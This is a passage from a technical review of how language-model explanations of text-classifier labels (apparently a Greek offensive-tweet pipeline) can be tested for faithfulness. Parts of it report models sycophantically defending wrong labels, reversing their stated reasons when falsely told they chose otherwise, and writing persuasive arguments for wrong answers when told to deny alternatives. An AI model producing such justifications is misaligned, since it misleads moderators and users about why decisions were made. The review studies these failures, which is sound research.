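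Lee and colleagues kept only the cases in which the unaided model had chosen the correct label, so that both explanations would defend the same decision. This suits their purpose, but it means the supplied label always matches the model's own label. As a result, *a* is 1 and S is 1 whatever the value of r, so both imaginary generators would have passed. They may have discarded many cases, because the task is hard. Smaller models from the same four families had a balanced accuracy of only 51% to 65% before training, where guessing gives 50%.

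The 92% figure also overstates how similar the explanations were. Two texts about the same image and message will share much of their content even if they reach opposite conclusions, and BERTScore tends to be high even for unrelated sentences. After rescaling to correct for that high baseline, BERTScore fell to 51.4%. ROUGE-L, which measures shared word sequences, was 40.3%. Lee and colleagues did not report the similarity between explanations of opposite labels for the same image, which would have shown how much of the 92% comes from the shared subject.

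They conclude only that the label may have limited influence on content when the model would have predicted it correctly anyway, and they acknowledge that this does not rule out after-the-fact justification. For a pipeline like the Greek one, the result suggests that a capable generator could explain most correct predictions without being told the label.

### Why association between label and explanation is not enough

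Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two further tests, both for joint models. The tests check whether the label and the explanation respond similarly to changes in the text, without removing or replacing the label.

The robustness equivalence test adds random noise to the numbers that represent the input words. If the label changes while the explanation stays sound, or the reverse, the two cannot be closely connected inside the model. For a CoS-E question about what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a relevant explanation up to a noise variance of 15. At 20 it did neither and produced fragments of the question. Across CoS-E v1.0, label accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20.

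The feature importance agreement test checks whether the same words matter to the label and the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues found the words most important to the label using gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in each input word would affect an output. They masked the top 10%, 20% or 30% of these words, retrained the model and measured the quality of its explanations. Then they did the reverse, masking the words most important to the explanation and measuring label accuracy. Both explanation quality and label accuracy fell more when the important words were masked than when random words were. The joint models passed both tests on all three datasets.

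Wiegreffe and colleagues describe these as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a faithful explanation. The tests are even less informative about whether a generator needs the label, because the label and the explanation can respond alike just because both depend on the same text. Enough noise in the clown tweet would mislead both Greek-BERT and a BART that ignored the label, and hiding the word "clown" would probably affect both. A label swap avoids this problem because it changes only the label.

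### Label swaps on instruction-following models

An instruction-following model can reject the label in a label swap, which BART cannot do. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) used this ability in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* to identify which words make a request to a chatbot safe or unsafe. They queried GPT-4o-mini twice about each request, once on why it was considered safe and once on why it was considered unsafe, so one query always contained the wrong label. The reply form had true-or-false fields for both labels, so the model could disagree. When asked why "Tell me how to hack into an account and steal personal data" was safe, GPT-4o-mini marked the request as unsafe and listed the incriminating words.

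Islam and Surdeanu used the listed words only if the model had supported the correct label both times. This left them with explanations for 65.7% of the requests in one dataset, 66.7% in another and 85.8% in a third. GPT-4o-mini therefore followed both labels on at most 34.3%, 33.3% and 14.2% of requests. The true rates may be lower, because these figures also include requests where it supported the wrong label both times. In the third dataset, fewer than 7% of requests are unsafe, and many of the others may be so harmless that it would be hard to argue convincingly for "unsafe".

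Islam and Surdeanu treat agreement with the wrong label as confirmation bias and discard the results. In label-conditional prompting, the developer wants this behaviour. GPT-4o-mini had an easy way to reject the label, whereas Meltemi was instructed to write only a single sentence on why the text had its label. The label-following rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a developer has to measure it with the prompt that the pipeline will use.

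Context can change which reply a model defends. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen language models choose the better of two chatbot replies and explain their choice. Wu then told each model that it had preferred the other reply and asked for more detail on why that reply was stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

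Many of the models seem to have relied on the reasons still visible in the conversation. When their first answer gave only the choice, without reasons, four models accepted the swap significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still detected nearly every swap. Social pressure had a much stronger effect. When Wu named a model's choice correctly but pushed it to change its mind, the median model did so 91.4% of the time.

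These rates don't carry over directly to explanations of text labels, because an explanation generator usually has no earlier choice in its prompt to contradict the label. It may therefore object less often than Wu's models did. Objections such as "This tweet does not seem offensive" belong in a separate category because they fail to support the supplied label but show that the model, unlike a text-only generator, read it.

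Wu also found that models accepted the swap more readily when their original preference had been weak. If the same holds for text labels, swapping labels on clear-cut tweets will underestimate how often the generator follows the classifier's real mistakes, many of which occur on ambiguous tweets. To learn about those mistakes, a developer should report the label-following rate separately for clear and ambiguous texts and check it against any natural conflicts the classifier has produced.

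## What does a generator write when given the wrong label?

A generator that receives a wrong label can argue for it, argue for another label or decline to explain it. In *EVADE*, language models almost never declined, even though the prompt said they could leave out the explanations if they thought the label was false. The study looked for labelling errors in a dataset of sentence pairs labelled "entailment", "neutral" or "contradiction". For each of 500 pairs, the researchers asked two Llama and two Qwen models for every distinct reason why each of the three labels fitted.

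Three of the models explained all three labels for nearly every pair. Qwen-7B explained an average of 2.87 labels per pair, so it skipped about 65 of the 1,500 labels. Four human experts had earlier labelled the same pairs and explained their choices, and together they covered 1.76 labels per pair. The comparison is not quite fair, because nobody had asked the experts to argue for labels they rejected. Still, about 620 of the 1,500 labels had no support from any expert, and Qwen-7B must have explained at least 555 of those.

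In 17 outputs, Llama-70B wrote a note instead of an explanation. For example, it wrote that nothing could explain why the statement was true because the context did not support it. The researchers deleted these notes because they wanted only explanations, but in a label swap the notes would count as objections.

### Scoring explanations alone and together

Each model then checked its own explanations. Given the sentence pair, the label and an explanation, it estimated the probability that the explanation made sense for the label. The researchers counted a label as an error if all of its explanations scored below a threshold. They set the threshold for each model and prompt, between 0.2 and 0.9, by comparing the results with human labels. They tried showing the model one explanation at a time, all of its own explanations for the pair, or the explanations from all four models, about 42 per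 pair.

| | Labels explained per pair | Average score, one at a time | Average score, with its own others | Average score, with all four models' | Labels left per pair (all four) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 3.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 2.35 |
| Llama-70B | 3.00 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 2.33 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.87 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 1.49 |
| Qwen-72B | 3.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 2.15 |
| Human experts | 1.76 | – | – | – | 1.50 |

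Every model gave lower scores when the prompt included rival explanations. An argument for "contradiction" may look acceptable alone but weak beside a good argument for "entailment". This comparison may not explain the whole drop, because the grouped prompts were also longer and asked for all the scores at once. *EVADE* suggests that long prompts may overwhelm the smaller models.

Lower scores help only if they go to labels that people would not choose. To test this, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on the remaining labels and had it predict how 100 people had divided their labels on other pairs. They measured the error with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. With all of Llama-70B's labels, the error was 0.118. It fell to 0.101 when Llama-70B scored its explanations one at a time, and to 0.072 when it scored them alongside those of all four models.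 For Qwen-7B, the same step raised the error from 0.108 to 0.257. Qwen-7B had cut its labels to 1.49 per pair, almost exactly the human figure, but had evidently discarded many that people would have chosen.

The scores also help somewhat to identify individual mistakes. When Llama-70B was given all four models' explanations, 31 of the 100 labels it ranked as most doubtful were ones the human experts had withdrawn on a second look. A random ranking would have found about 15. The smaller models did little better than chance. A large model can therefore partly recognise a poor label, but it will still explain that label when asked.

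The phrase "makes sense for the label" in the scoring prompt can also be read in two ways. One judge might give the false claim about the drummer a high score because it supports "contradiction", while another might give it a low score because it is untrue, so these scores do not measure the label-following rate.

### Arguing for the second-best answer

Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, measured how explanations of wrong answers affect people. They took 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and picked a wrong answer to each that seemed only slightly worse than the correct one. They prompted a model to convince the audience that this answer was definitely correct, and not to acknowledge that any other was possible. Crowd workers rated how convincing the answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading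 the explanation.

GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. Claude's raised it much less, from 3.66 to 3.72, as did GPT-3.5's, from 3.74 to 3.84. All three rises were statistically significant, but their size is in doubt. Workers rated the same questions and answers before seeing the explanations, so the three starting averages should have been about equal. They differ by up to 0.78, which is more than the largest rise. The average for GPT-4 started lowest, so it had the most room to rise, but it was still the lowest after the explanations.

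Part of the rise in ratings may also come from asking people the same question twice. Ajwani and colleagues did not include a group that read an empty explanation, and they suggest testing whether uninformative explanations would raise the ratings too. They also report poor agreement between workers. The study is reasonable evidence that an explanation can make a nearly correct answer more convincing, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

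Ajwani and colleagues repeated the ratings with three language models as judges. Mixtral's average barely changed after it read the explanations, from 2.61 to 2.59, while Vicuna's rose from 1.64 to 3.01 and WizardLM's from 3.35 to 3.70. Mixtral may have been defaulting to the middle score, because on one set of sentence pairs it gave every answer a 3 after seeing an explanation. Each judge's published average after reading is also identical to two decimal places for all three explanation writers. That is unlikely with three different sets of texts, so these results deserve little weight.

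The sentence-pair test was easier than it might seem because the only wrong label was "neutral". Ajwani and colleagues had models argue for that label on 600 pairs whose correct label was "entailment" or "contradiction". They left out swaps between those two labels because they found it almost impossible for people or models to write a logical enough argument. The models in *EVADE* explained such swapped labels anyway, which is better evidence of their compliance than of the strength of their arguments.

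A generator can appear to follow the label it was given while giving a reason for a different one. GPT-4 did this in one of its arguments for "neutral". The premise described two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water from a dirt path, and the hypothesis was that two boys were throwing pebbles into water. GPT-4 wrote that "neutral" was correct because the hypothesis was accurate but left out details such as the boys' clothes. An accurate hypothesis is a reason for "entailment", so a judge who had the label definitions but could not see which label GPT-4 was defending would probably choose "entailment".

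Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to look for persuasion strategies, and it detected some reframing of the question in 92 to 95% of explanations of sentence pairs. If that is right, the models often justified a wrong label by changing what the label meant.

### Wrong labels for hateful posts

Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (*SMARTER*, 2025) deliberately collected explanations of wrong labels for offensive-language detection. Their main dataset, HateXplain, sorts social media posts into "hate", "offensive" and "normal". They prompted two models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters and a T5 with 3 billion, to explain both the correct label and each incorrect label for every post. They say this exploits the models' sycophancy, their tendency to go along with whatever a prompt asserts.

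*SMARTER* trained Llama with direct preference optimisation, using the explanation of the correct label as the preferred text and the explanation of a wrong label as the rejected one. With 256 training posts per label, this raised Llama's F1 score, averaged over the three labels, from 0.58 to 0.64. *SCOTT* had instead used explanations of wrong answers to teach a model to follow whatever reasons it received. A generator trained as in *SMARTER* should become better at resisting wrong labels, which would make it worse at explaining a classifier's mistakes.

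Even when given the correct label, the models did not always use it. To compare the two trained models' explanations, Nghiem and colleagues gave both the correct labels for 384 posts. For 42 of these posts, the output contained a different label. They attribute this to behaviour ingrained by earlier training.

The figure also suggests how often the models accepted a label they would not have chosen. Their F1 scores on test posts were only 0.60 and 0.63. If the 384 posts were equally hard, each model would have chosen a different label for roughly 140 to 155 of them, so it rejected the supplied label in at most about 30% of these conflicts. The share could be higher if the models had trained on some of the posts, because there would have been fewer conflicts. Even when a model returns the supplied label, its reasons may not support that label.

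Nghiem and colleagues did check whether explanations supported their labels, but for labels the models had chosen themselves. GPT-4o-mini judged between 96.4% and 99.6% of the explanations to be consistent with their labels, and one of the researchers agreed with it almost perfectly on a sample of 150 (Cohen's kappa 0.92). Neither *SMARTER* nor *EVADE* swapped sentiment labels, so their results may not apply to the sentiment half of the Greek pipeline.

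### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, the wrong label was a false statement about the model's own decision. Most of the models nearly always rejected it, but a model that accepts it may reverse its reasons completely. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 first preferred Response B because it steered the conversation towards practical steps, and called A vague. When told that it had preferred A, it wrote that A was focused and clear, while B introduced a confusing tangent.

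Wu also ran a version with 50 people. In four of their 20 comparisons, the page that asked for their reasons showed the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed 9% of these swaps, and many justified the reply they had rejected. The participants could no longer see both replies, while the models still had the whole conversation, so this result does not show that people are more gullible than models.

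A generator explaining another model's label, such as Greek-BERT's, has no earlier choice of its own to look back at, so it has to assess the tweet itself and then decide whether to mention a disagreement. Accepting the label also doesn't have to mean accepting a false claim, since it can be true that the classifier chose "offensive" even if the tweet is harmless.

Advice from another model is a closer comparison. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city and was then told what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. These averages include trials in which the advice agreed with Gemma or was blank.

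If the result for latitudes also holds for tweets, a generator will object to the classifier's label more often when the prompt makes it write its own label first. Such a prompt would suit a developer who wants to catch mistakes, but not one who needs an explanation of every prediction.

### Following the label or respecting the text

A generator that defends any label it receives passes a label swap perfectly. For the same reason, its explanation is no evidence that the label is right, because it would have written an equally supportive one for a wrong label. Let *s* be the share of correct labels for which a generator writes a supporting explanation, and *w* the same share for wrong labels. By Bayes' rule, a supporting explanation changes the odds that the label is correct as follows:

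odds after reading = odds before reading × s/w

If *s* and *w* are equal, the odds stay the same. Suppose that a classifier is right 93% of the time, which is odds of about 13 to 1. A compliant generator supports 97% of labels, right or wrong. A resistant one supports 97% of correct labels but only 29% of wrong ones, so its supporting explanations raise the odds to about 44 to 1. For 1,000 predictions, the results would be:

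| | Compliant generator | Resistant generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction, supporting explanation | 68 | 20 |
| Wrong prediction, no supporting explanation | 2 | 50 |
| Correct prediction, no supporting explanation | 28 | 28 |

With the resistant generator, 78 predictions lack a supporting explanation, and 50 of them (64%) are wrong, so a moderator could find most of the classifier's mistakes by reviewing those 78 tweets. With the compliant generator, only about 7% of the predictions that lack a supporting explanation are wrong, which is no higher than the classifier's overall error rate. However, the 50 mistakes found with the resistant generator are successes in a test of error detection but failures in a test of support for the predicted label.

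The calculation depends only on whether an explanation supports its label, but a reader can also judge how good the reasons are. This helps when the argument for the wrong label is clearly weaker, although people found GPT-3's explanations of why non-hateful tweets were hateful more persuasive than its explanations of the correct label.

Readers also have to know what the labels mean. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2022) proves that some false labels cannot be detected without this knowledge. Suppose a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats, and gives matching explanations. An honest system trained on data with the two names swapped would produce the same output, so nobody could tell which system was honest from the labels and explanations alone. Most readers know roughly what "offensive" means, but they may not know how a platform defines a narrower category.

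A set of explanations that covers every label equally has a similar weakness. *EVADE* adapted its prompt from *A Rose by Any Other Name* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which used language models to estimate how 100 people would divide their labels on a sentence pair. Without explanations, Llama 3's estimates had a KL divergence of 0.259 from the human labels. This worsened to 0.295 when the prompt contained one generated explanation for each label, but improved to 0.234 when the number of explanations for each label matched the choices of four human annotators. Human explanations gave a similar result (0.238). GPT-4o improved slightly with one explanation per label, but much more with the matched set. Most of the information about which labels people favour therefore came from the human choices.

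### Letting the generator object

For explanations to expose mistakes, the generator needs a way to reject the label, and *EVADE* suggests that allowing it to give no explanation is not enough. Islam and Surdeanu had more success with a true-or-false reply form, with which GPT-4o-mini usually kept to the correct label. The studies used different models and tasks, so the reply form may not explain the difference. A direct test would give one generator the same swapped labels with both kinds of prompt.

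*Explain the Flag* (Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, 2026) builds such a decision into a system for English, French and Greek tweets. Software first looks for words from a list of derogatory terms. If it finds one, a language model receives the tweet and a description of the word's meanings, decides whether this use is derogatory, and explains why. The model can therefore dismiss harmless uses of listed words, such as the Greek word for "sister", which can also be a slur against gay men. A parallel check looks for tweets that attack a group without using a listed word, and the system flags a tweet if either check finds hate speech. This design largely avoids the conflict between label and text because the models that explain the decision also make it, but it doesn't help a platform that has to explain the output of an existing classifier.

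A generator may refuse to explain a label because the text is offensive, whether or not the label is correct. Liartis and colleagues replaced the standard Llama-3.1-8B in English and French because its safety restrictions interfered too much, and Wu lost 31% of the Command-A trials to content moderation. A reply form should therefore distinguish "this label does not fit" from "I cannot discuss this text". The developer should also count how often the generator rejects correct labels, since it could catch every wrong label by rejecting all labels.

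If a classifier wrongly removes a harmless tweet and the generator rejects the label instead of explaining it, the person who wrote the tweet gets no explanation. Sending such cases to a human moderator would make use of the rejection, which a second prompt insisting on an explanation would discard.

### Explanations for both labels side by side

Ajwani and colleagues recommend asking a model for reasons for several answers, to offset the model's selective use of facts. Wang and colleagues had already tried this on people in their study of GPT-3 and hateful tweets. Some participants saw one explanation, while others saw an explanation of why the tweet was hateful and then one of why it was not.

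Showing both explanations together removed most of the effect that single explanations had on ratings. Non-hateful tweets averaged 3.16 out of 5 for hatefulness without an explanation and 3.14 with the pair, whereas single explanations had moved the average by more than 0.4 in either direction. Hateful tweets averaged 3.96 without an explanation and 3.97 with the pair. With pairs of longer explanations, in which GPT-3 reasoned step by step, the averages were 3.13 for non-hateful tweets and 4.11 for hateful ones. Neither differed significantly from the ratings without explanations.

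A stable average can hide changes in both directions. Wang and colleagues also compared the majority verdict on each tweet with the verdict of people who had seen no explanation. The verdicts differed on roughly 20% of tweets. A significant number still differed with the short pairs, and fewer did with the step-by-step pairs. Wang and colleagues call these differences misclassifications, but they compared the verdicts with three other people's opinions, not with the correct label. Two groups of three would often disagree about tweets this contested even without explanations, and the study had no second group without explanations to show how often.

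The step-by-step pairs averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the short pairs, and 69 of the 300 people who rated them did not scroll far enough to read everything. Excluding those 69 people further reduced the number of changed verdicts. Wang and colleagues suspect that some people read only the first explanation, which argued that the tweet was hateful. A moderation tool could vary the order and keep both explanations short enough to fit on one screen.

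At best, the pairs returned people to the judgement they would have made unaided, which was not always good. Without explanations, people already rated the non-hateful tweets slightly above the middle of the scale, and the pairs did not change that. Asking GPT-3 only for the context of a tweet, without supplying a label, lowered the average rating of the non-hateful tweets to 2.82 and left that of the hateful tweets at 4.05. On average, the context separated the two groups more than the pairs did, even though participants rated it the least informative kind of explanation. The context also led people to judge some hateful tweets as non-hateful, so leaving out the label does not make an explanation neutral.

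## Does supporting the predicted label mean explaining the classifier?

A generator that always supports the predicted label may still be wrong about why the classifier chose it. If the generator receives only the text and the label, training it to follow the label better cannot fix this.

### Two classifiers with the same explanation

Let f₁ and f₂ be two classifiers that give the text *x* the same label *y* for different reasons. The generator writes each possible explanation *e* with probability p(e|x,y), which depends only on the text and the label. Since f₁(x) = f₂(x) = y,

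p(e|x,f₁(x)) = p(e|x,y) = p(e|x,f₂(x))

for every *e*. A generator that always writes the same sentence for the same input therefore writes the same sentence for both classifiers. If it chooses its words partly at random, the sentences may differ, but each one is equally likely for either classifier.

Suppose that f₁ flags insults and f₂ flags any mention of refugees:

| Tweet | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
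| The refugees' committee is run by clowns. | offensive | offensive |
| The refugees' committee is run by volunteers. | not offensive | offensive |
| The chess committee is run by clowns. | offensive | not offensive |

For the tweet about refugees and clowns, the generator receives the same input from both classifiers and might write, "The tweet insults the committee's members by calling them clowns." This is true of the tweet, supports the label and correctly explains f₁'s prediction, but it is wrong about f₂'s. An explanation that cited both the insult and the refugees would be partly wrong about each classifier. A platform that used f₂ would remove harmless tweets about refugees, and an explanation that cited only the insult would not reveal this.

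Where the classifiers disagree, the explanations differ only because the labels differ. Anyone with the generator, the texts and the labels could produce all the explanations without running the classifier. The explanation E therefore gives no information about the classifier's reason R beyond what the text X and the label Y already give, that is, I(E;R|X,Y) = 0. So an association between label and explanation, though necessary for faithfulness, is not sufficient.

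The explanation can still be right. If 90% of classifiers trained on such tweets relied on insults, an explanation citing the insult would be correct for 90% of them. But that figure would come from knowledge of classifiers in general, and reading the explanation would not change it.

The proof assumes that one generator serves both classifiers. A developer could instead train a separate generator for each classifier, using information about how that classifier behaves, and the explanations could then differ. BART had no such training, because Meltemi wrote its examples from human labels. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) recognises the limit in its own tests on sentence pairs, noting that even a generator given the label and both sentences need not be faithful. For comparison, it creates deliberately bad explanations by giving a generator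 only the label or only one of the sentences.

### The case for justification

Hendricks and colleagues accepted this limit when they aimed for justification rather than introspection. A justification shows how the evidence fits a decision. If a platform removes someone's tweet, they may want to know which words broke which rule, and they can check the answer against the tweet. Similarly, lawyers assess whether the reasons in a written judgment support the ruling, and don't expect the judgment to record everything that influenced the judge.

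Ignoring the classifier's internals also has practical advantages. The generator works with any classifier, including a commercial one that returns only labels, and a developer who replaces Greek-BERT can keep BART. Adding explanations doesn't change the classifier, so its accuracy stays the same. Systems that write the explanation first can lose accuracy, as the ExplainThenPredict models of Camburu and colleagues did.

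Some uses of explanations don't involve the classifier's reasons. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) added explanations to the worked examples in a model's prompt. They compared explanations written by people, by the model itself and by an outside model that received each text with its correct label. Across six benchmarks and four models, explanations often raised accuracy on classification tasks, and the outside model's explanations were competitive with human ones. The outside model writes its explanations without reference to the models being prompted, so the same set can be used for all of them.

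Dhaini and colleagues also selected the models' own explanations by measured faithfulness, but the average gains were small. Results were worse when explanations came from other examples, so their content did matter. However, these explanations all supported correct labels, and a generator that serves a classifier also has to explain wrong ones.

Sun treats utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal, as a separate standard from plausibility and faithfulness. Whether a justification has utility depends on the goal:

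| Goal | What the explanation has to be right about | Is a justification enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show a reader how a tweet breaks a rule | The tweet and the rule | Yes |
| Provide worked examples for another model | The text and its correct label | Yes |
| Help a moderator check a label | The tweet and the rule | Yes, if weak reasons are easy to recognise |
| Tell an author how to reword a tweet so that it passes | The classifier | No |
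| Predict how the classifier will label new tweets | The classifier | No |
| Find out whether the classifier reacts to a group's name | The classifier | No |

Someone who reads that their tweet about the refugees' committee is offensive because of the word "clowns" may replace the word with "volunteers" and post again. The new tweet passes under f₁, but f₂ still blocks it. The explanation describes the rule well but misleads an author whose tweets are screened by f₂.

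The wording of an explanation can suggest that it explains the classifier when it only supports the predicted label. A generator that has only the text and the label can write "The tweet is offensive because it insults the members," which is a claim about the tweet. It has no basis for writing "The system flagged this tweet because it insults the members," because that describes why the classifier chose the label.

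### Changing the text

An explanation written after the prediction can still be faithful. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation to reflect how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which also requires the prediction to depend on the explanation. In a predict-then-explain system the label comes first, so the explanation cannot have caused it. The explanation could still describe the cause correctly, although Kumar and Talukdar point out that nothing in the design ensures this.

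Researchers usually don't know a model's actual reasoning, so they cannot compare an explanation with it directly. But they can change the text and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. The explanation about clowns implies that "The refugees' committee is run by volunteers" should not be labeled offensive. This prediction is right for f₁ and wrong for f₂, so the test distinguishes two classifiers that the explanation alone could not.

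Chen and colleagues used this method on models that explain their own answers. When they asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, it answered yes and explained that people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered no. The explanation was factually correct but misleading about how GPT-4 answers similar questions.

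Precision, the share of such inferences that are correct, was 83.9% on StrategyQA when GPT-4 wrote its explanation after the answer and 81.1% when it wrote the explanation first. People's ratings of plausibility were almost uncorrelated with precision (0.012). Noise in the ratings does not account for this, since different people's ratings had a correlation of 0.388 with one another. Training a generator to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to improve precision.

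Precision alone doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because people might have guessed many answers without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures the difference by having other models predict a model's behaviour with and without that model's explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model explained, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. These models explained their own behaviour, so the gains do not apply to a generator that has only another model's label.

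A model can also try to change its own prediction by rewriting a text. *Mind the Gap* tested such rewrites from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and found that they did not always change the prediction.

### Inserting a word

Working out what an explanation implies takes judgement, but *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test that a program can run. The program inserts a word or short phrase into the text and checks whether the label changes. If it does, the insertion influenced the new label, and the new explanation counts as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the insertion.

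In one example, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model labelled the pair "neutral". When "blue" was added before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the colour.

The same test can show that the generator in the refugee example isn't explaining the classifier. The classifier f₂ labels "The chess committee is run by clowns" as "not offensive". Inserting "refugee" before "chess" changes the label to "offensive", so an explanation that mentions only the clowns fails the test. Under f₁, the insertion doesn't change the label, so it doesn't test the explanation.

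To find effective insertions, Atanasova and colleagues trained an editor, a model that fills gaps in a text with words that suit a given label. They gave it a label other than the predicted one and tried four insertions at each of four positions. They also tried random adjectives and adverbs. Their four explanation systems all used T5-Base. In two of them a joint model produced both outputs, and in the other two separate models did. One system of each kind generated explanations conditioned on a label. The table gives the share of all test examples for which some insertion changed the label without appearing in the explanation:

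| System | Explanation conditioned on a label | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | No | 34.63% | 51.06% | 48.20% |
| Joint model | Yes | 31.05% | 48.62% | 42.90% |
| Separate models | No | 35.63% | 59.04% | 48.70% |
| Separate models | Yes | 37.04% | 52.02% | 51.90% |

ComVE consists of pairs of sentences, one of which contradicts common sense. Conditioning on a label lowered the joint model's failure rate on all three datasets, but lowered the separate models' rate only on CoS-E. The label therefore does little to prevent this kind of failure. The separate system with a label also differs from the Greek pipeline because it generates an explanation for every label and uses them to choose a label, whereas Greek-BERT never receives an explanation.

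The percentages depend on how many insertions the researchers try and how good the editor is, so they don't estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. An insertion may also change the prediction indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to other words. An explanation that mentions those words might then be correct. Atanasova and colleagues think such cases are rare but did not test this.

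Their other test builds a new input from the explanation. One model labelled a pair "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The researchers made "People are talking" the premise and "They are having a chat" the hypothesis, and the model labelled this pair "entailment", so the stated reason was not enough to produce the "neutral" label. Such failures affected 7.7% to 9.7% of all e-SNLI test pairs, although fewer than half of the explanations could be converted into new inputs. On ComVE, where every explanation could be converted, 22.7% to 40.3% failed.

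Both tests compare a model's outputs with one another. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that many tests of this type measure self-consistency, which is a weaker property than faithfulness. Failing such a test is evidence of a problem with the explanation, but passing one doesn't show what happened inside the model.

### Mentioning the right words and leaving out the rest

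Siegel and colleagues found that an explanation can always pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input, because the repeated text includes the inserted word. Such an explanation doesn't show which words mattered. A useful explanation also has to leave out words that made no difference.

They also objected to counting only changes of label. An insertion that raises a label's probability from 49% to 51% can change the prediction and count as influential, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% does not count at all. Their Correlational Counterfactual Test replaces the yes-or-no change with the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the insertion, P, and after it, Q:

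TVD(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

The sum runs over the labels *k*. If an insertion raises the probability of "offensive" from 0.30 to 0.80, the probability of "not offensive" falls from 0.70 to 0.20, and the distance is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. It is positive if explanations mention influential words more often than less influential ones, and zero if mention and influence are unrelated.

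Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama-2, and the insertion test and the correlation ranked ECQA and e-SNLI in opposite order. On ECQA, which has everyday-knowledge questions, explanations from the largest model omitted an influential word 24.1% of the time when the model predicted first. This was the lowest failure rate on any dataset, but the correlation was only 0.083. ECQA explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words matter. On e-SNLI, the same model failed the insertion test more often, at 29.3%, but had a higher correlation of 0.411.

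The follow-up, by Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, covers 62 models from eight families. It introduces a simpler score, phi-CCT, which needs only the predicted labels. Let *b* be the share of insertions that change the label and *m* the share that the explanations mention. Let *t* be the share mentioned among insertions that change the label, and *u* the share mentioned among those that don't. Then

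φ = (t − u) √[b(1 − b) / (m(1 − m))]

Suppose that 20 of 100 insertions change the label. Three generators might produce these results:

| Generator | Mentions, label changed (of 20) | Mentions, label unchanged (of 80) | Failures on the insertion test | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 15 | 20 | 25% | 0.42 |
| Repeats three quarters of the words | 15 | 60 | 25% | 0 |
| Repeats every word | 20 | 80 | 0% | undefined |

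The insertion test cannot distinguish the selective generator from the one that repeats three quarters of the text, and the generator that repeats everything scores best on it. φ is undefined for that last generator because its mentions never vary.

Across the models and prompts in the 2025 study, phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the original correlational score, while the plain insertion test accounted for 6%. Larger models scored higher within each family. Instruction-tuned models were not clearly better than pretrained models that imitated human explanations. Much of the difference between these two groups came from length, since longer explanations mention more words of both kinds, which raises both *t* and *u*.

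That comparison suggests a limit on what a high score can prove. The pretrained models learned the style of their explanations from people who knew nothing about the models. Siegel and colleagues suggest that if a problem has one natural solution and a model is good enough to find it, a plausible explanation may also be the faithful one. A generator given only the text and the label could benefit in the same way. It sees the inserted word and the new label, and an insertion that turns a friendly tweet into an insult is worth mentioning whatever the classifier did. The generator would probably score well with f₁ and badly with f₂, even though it has equally little information about both.

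For this reason, they propose testing cases in which the plausible reason and the real one differ, for example by rewarding a model for using information it has been told to ignore. The existing tests are also limited. They insert only single adjectives and adverbs. If a tweet already contains one insult, adding a second may barely change the probabilities, even though the second would have been enough by itself. A program that searches for the inserted word misses synonyms and counts "the word 'blue' is irrelevant" as a mention.

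*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses the same idea in its training reward. A model that repeated the whole input would lose the reward whenever the insertion had no effect.

### Adding highlighted words to the generator's input

The two-classifier argument need not apply to a generator that receives evidence of why the classifier made its prediction. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents G-TEx, a system built on T5 and BART that gives the generator the words that mattered most to a prediction. In the refugee example, a good highlighting method would mark "clowns" for f₁ and "refugees'" for f₂, so the generator's inputs would differ even though the labels were the same.

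The method has four steps:

1. Train a base model to predict only the label.
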